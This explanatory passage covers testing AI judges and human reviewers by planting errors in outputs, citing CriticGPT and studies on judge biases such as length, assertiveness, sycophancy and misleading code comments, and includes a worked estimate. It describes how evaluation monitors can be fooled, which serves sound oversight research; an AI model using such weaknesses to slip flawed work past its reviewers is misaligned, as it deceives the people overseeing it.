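Testers can measure the shared blind spot directly by putting errors into outputs themselves, because they then know the errors are there whether or not anyone reports them. For example, a tester can add an invented clinical trial to each of 200 sound medical answers and count how many of these errors get past people, past the judge, and past both. OpenAI's researchers tested CriticGPT this way.

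Xu and colleagues built answers from lists of true and false statements, so they knew exactly how good each one was. They added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to some answers, regardless of how many of the statements were true. Five of the 30 answers in each set were entirely correct. When the researchers ranked the answers by Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts, on average only half of the correct ones made the top five, and more comparisons didn't help. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time. The strongest of the 15 judges showed no such bias.

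Other tests plant misleading cues instead of errors. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covered 12 biases, including biases towards length, assertiveness and sycophancy, and found that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model when it came out in 2025, was highly susceptible to several. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 judges of computer code. All gave unstable judgments when the researchers changed the order of the answers, renamed variables or added misleading comments, none of which affects whether a program works.

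Scoring a test with planted errors can also depend on a model's judgment. A judge may criticise a flawed answer for the wrong reason, so the scorer has to decide whether the criticism is about the planted error. In parts of *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a small language model made these decisions without a human audit, although the paper checks those results against others that didn't need the small model.

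Planted errors can also replace the faulty capture-recapture estimate. Suppose the tester plants 200 errors among the outputs, and people and the judge together find 177 of them, or 88.5%. If they find real flaws at the same rate, the 885 they found imply a total of 1,000, which is correct. But planted errors are often cruder than real ones and so easier to find. If they found 194 of the planted errors, the estimated total would be about 912, with only 27 flaws unseen, which is almost as far off as the capture-recapture estimate.

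A tester can make planted errors subtler by copying failures that audits have uncovered, but this method leaves out failures that nobody has noticed. For example, a tester who has never heard of works councils won't think of deleting the works council consultation from a staff proposal, and a judge that catches every error she planted may still miss that omission.
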